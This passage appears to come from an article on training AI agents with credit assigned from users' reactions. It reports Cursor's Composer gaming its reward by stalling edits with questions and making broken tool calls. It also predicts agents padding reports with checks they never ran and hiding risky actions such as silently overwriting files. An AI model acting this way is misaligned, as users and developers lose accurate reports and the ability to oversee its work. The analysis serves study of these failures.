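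Corrections also differ in how precisely they identify a step. Baumann and colleagues describe a user who asked for a change to a README file and saw the agent start running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, which leaves little doubt about which step was wrong. Another user sent a screenshot showing that a feature was still broken after the agent had reported fixing it. That complaint could refer to any step in the attempted fix, to the failure to test it, or to the report.

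Developers can still learn something about an agent's overall quality from users' corrections. *SWE-Together* (2026), which replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that agents that needed more correction tended to perform much worse. But *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) points out that users don't always express their opinion in the next message. For example, a user who has noticed the deletion might just ask for the April total.

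### The next message as feedback on a stretch of steps

In a study from August 2026, Zhao and colleagues attached each user message to everything the agent had done since the previous one. A reaction counts as +1 if the user confirms something, provides information that the agent asked for, or ends the conversation. It counts as −1 if the user challenges the agent, asks what it means, or changes their mind, and as 0 if the reaction is vague. The method compares the reaction with those at the same point in other runs of the task:

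credit = outcome credit + 0.5 × (reaction − average reaction) / standard deviation of the reactions

Suppose five of eight users confirm at some point and three challenge the agent. The average reaction is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97, so a challenge lowers the credit by 0.65 and a confirmation raises it by 0.39. If a challenged run still succeeds and gets an outcome credit of +0.58, the steps before the challenge end up at −0.07, while the run's other steps can keep a positive credit.

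The method gives all the steps between two messages the same credit, so it helps most when the user writes often. If the invoice user writes nothing until step 40, the method doesn't change how the blame spreads over the 40 steps. If they also write after steps 10 and 24, a complaint after step 24 about the deleted file applies only to steps 11 to 24. But a friendly reply after step 10 would credit the agent for misreading the dates.

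The researchers trained agents for customer service and compared them with agents trained on outcomes alone. Averaged over nine sets of tasks and three training runs, the success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. They also attached the reactions incorrectly on purpose, in single training runs of the smaller model:

| How training used the reactions | Average success |
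|---|---|
| Not at all | 34.7% |
| Attached to the steps just before the reaction | 39.4% |
| Moved by one exchange | 33.9% |
| Made positive or negative at random | 32.7% |
| Reversed, so that complaints counted as praise | 15.1% |

This is the most direct evidence that the place of the credit matters. When the same reactions moved by one exchange, the benefit disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method works when the next message shows a consequence of what the agent just did. Their main evidence comes from Telecom, a set of tasks in which users follow instructions on their own phones and report what happened. The larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one version of these tasks. Outside the two Telecom sets, its average rose only from 43.7% to 44.0%, and its results got worse on two of the three retail sets.

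The Telecom results can't support this conclusion directly, because the researchers trained the agents only on airline and retail tasks, so no Telecom user's reaction affected the credit. The agents must have learned something from those tasks that also helped in Telecom, perhaps to let users do their part. In one example, the agent trained on outcomes kept trying to operate the user's phone itself until it reached the error limit. The other agent made the same mistake twice, then asked the user to make the changes.

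Reactions can also help when outcomes provide no information. Over the whole of training, all runs had the same result in 39% of groups with the smaller model and 31% with the larger one. The outcome credit in those groups was zero, but the reactions could still differ.

A language model played the users in this study and gave each message a hidden label, such as confirming or challenging. With real users, developers would have to infer these labels from the messages. They would also have to decide which reactions count as complaints. Zhao and colleagues' rule counts a user's change of mind against the agent even if the agent did nothing to cause it, whereas the classifier in *SWE-WhatIf* counts a change of direction as pushback only if the agent's work prompted it.

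### Training on real users' messages

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a model on real conversations with chatbots. When a user's next message showed dissatisfaction, they used it to rewrite the previous reply and trained the model to prefer the new version. The model became better at following instructions and adapting to users. In a chat, this rule rarely picks the wrong target because the user is usually responding to the latest reply. Applied to an agent, the same rule would rewrite only the final report and leave the misread dates uncorrected.

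A model can also estimate which parts of its work a message refers to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that gives almost no credit or blame when the next message has nothing to do with the reply. The agent would therefore receive almost none if the user simply moved on to the April invoices. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses both the user's replies and tool output, so an action can receive feedback long before the user writes again.

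Cursor has trained its coding agent with feedback on individual turns. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, then makes hundreds of valid tool calls. The one failed call hardly affects the final reward. The developers therefore insert a hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model toward the probabilities it produced with the hint, for that turn only. The announcement gives no separate scores for this technique, so it is unclear how much it helped. The technique also requires a person or program to find the faulty turn first.

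### Polished final reports

Suppose users see only the final report, and they approve 60% of wrong totals if the report lists many checks and 40% if it doesn't. Training will then make such lists more common, whether or not the agent made the checks. This would happen even if every step got equal credit. Giving all the credit to step 40 would make the problem worse, since step 6 would get none and training would not teach the agent to read dates more carefully.

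This is a prediction for agents' reports, since none of the training studies above measured whether reports became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The closest example is the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, but it affected conversations rather than reports on long tasks. A developer could test the prediction by comparing the checks a report lists with those in the log, before and after training.

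### Fewer visible risks

If users punish alarming steps, an agent will probably learn to avoid them or make them less visible. In the invoice run, it might ask before deleting a file, which would be an improvement. But it might instead overwrite the file with an empty one, which would do the same damage without putting the word "delete" in the log.

Some evidence for avoidance comes from Composer, a Cursor agent trained on real users' reactions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Left unchecked, this would have made edits much rarer, so the team changed the reward. Composer also learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the developers had been throwing out runs with invalid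 calls. They fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

Both habits came from how Cursor calculated rewards, not from users misjudging causes, but they show that an agent can learn to avoid blame without doing better work. Training on users' reactions also brought improvements. In a test of Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. Fewer complaints alone wouldn't show that the work had improved, since users also complain less about problems they can't see.

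### Fewer unrewarded checks

A ledger comparison that finds no discrepancies doesn't change the total, and a user may notice only that it took time. Rules that give more credit to steps that visibly lead to success could therefore train agents to run such checks less often.

Step-level credit shortens runs. With HCAPO, agents in WebShop took about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 under equal credit, and iStar also shortened runs there. Success rates rose at the same time, so most of the omitted steps were probably unnecessary. But neither study reports whether the agents skipped checks, such as rereading a product's details before buying it. Tan and colleagues count an action as redundant if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 or less after learning that the run succeeded. This measure could count a useful precaution as redundant, because the precaution may seem unnecessary once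 the run is known to have succeeded.

The collapse in Qian and colleagues' experiment suggests that training can fail when useful steps earn no credit of their own. Those steps were questions, however, so it is still a prediction that agents will drop checks. HCAPO partly guards against this by canceling deductions in successful runs, but it still gives a check less credit than the steps it favors. A developer could test the prediction by training one version of the invoice agent with equal credit and another with step credit, then counting how often each compares its total with the ledger. Some tasks would need to contain errors that the comparison catches, because otherwise the agent should learn to skip it.
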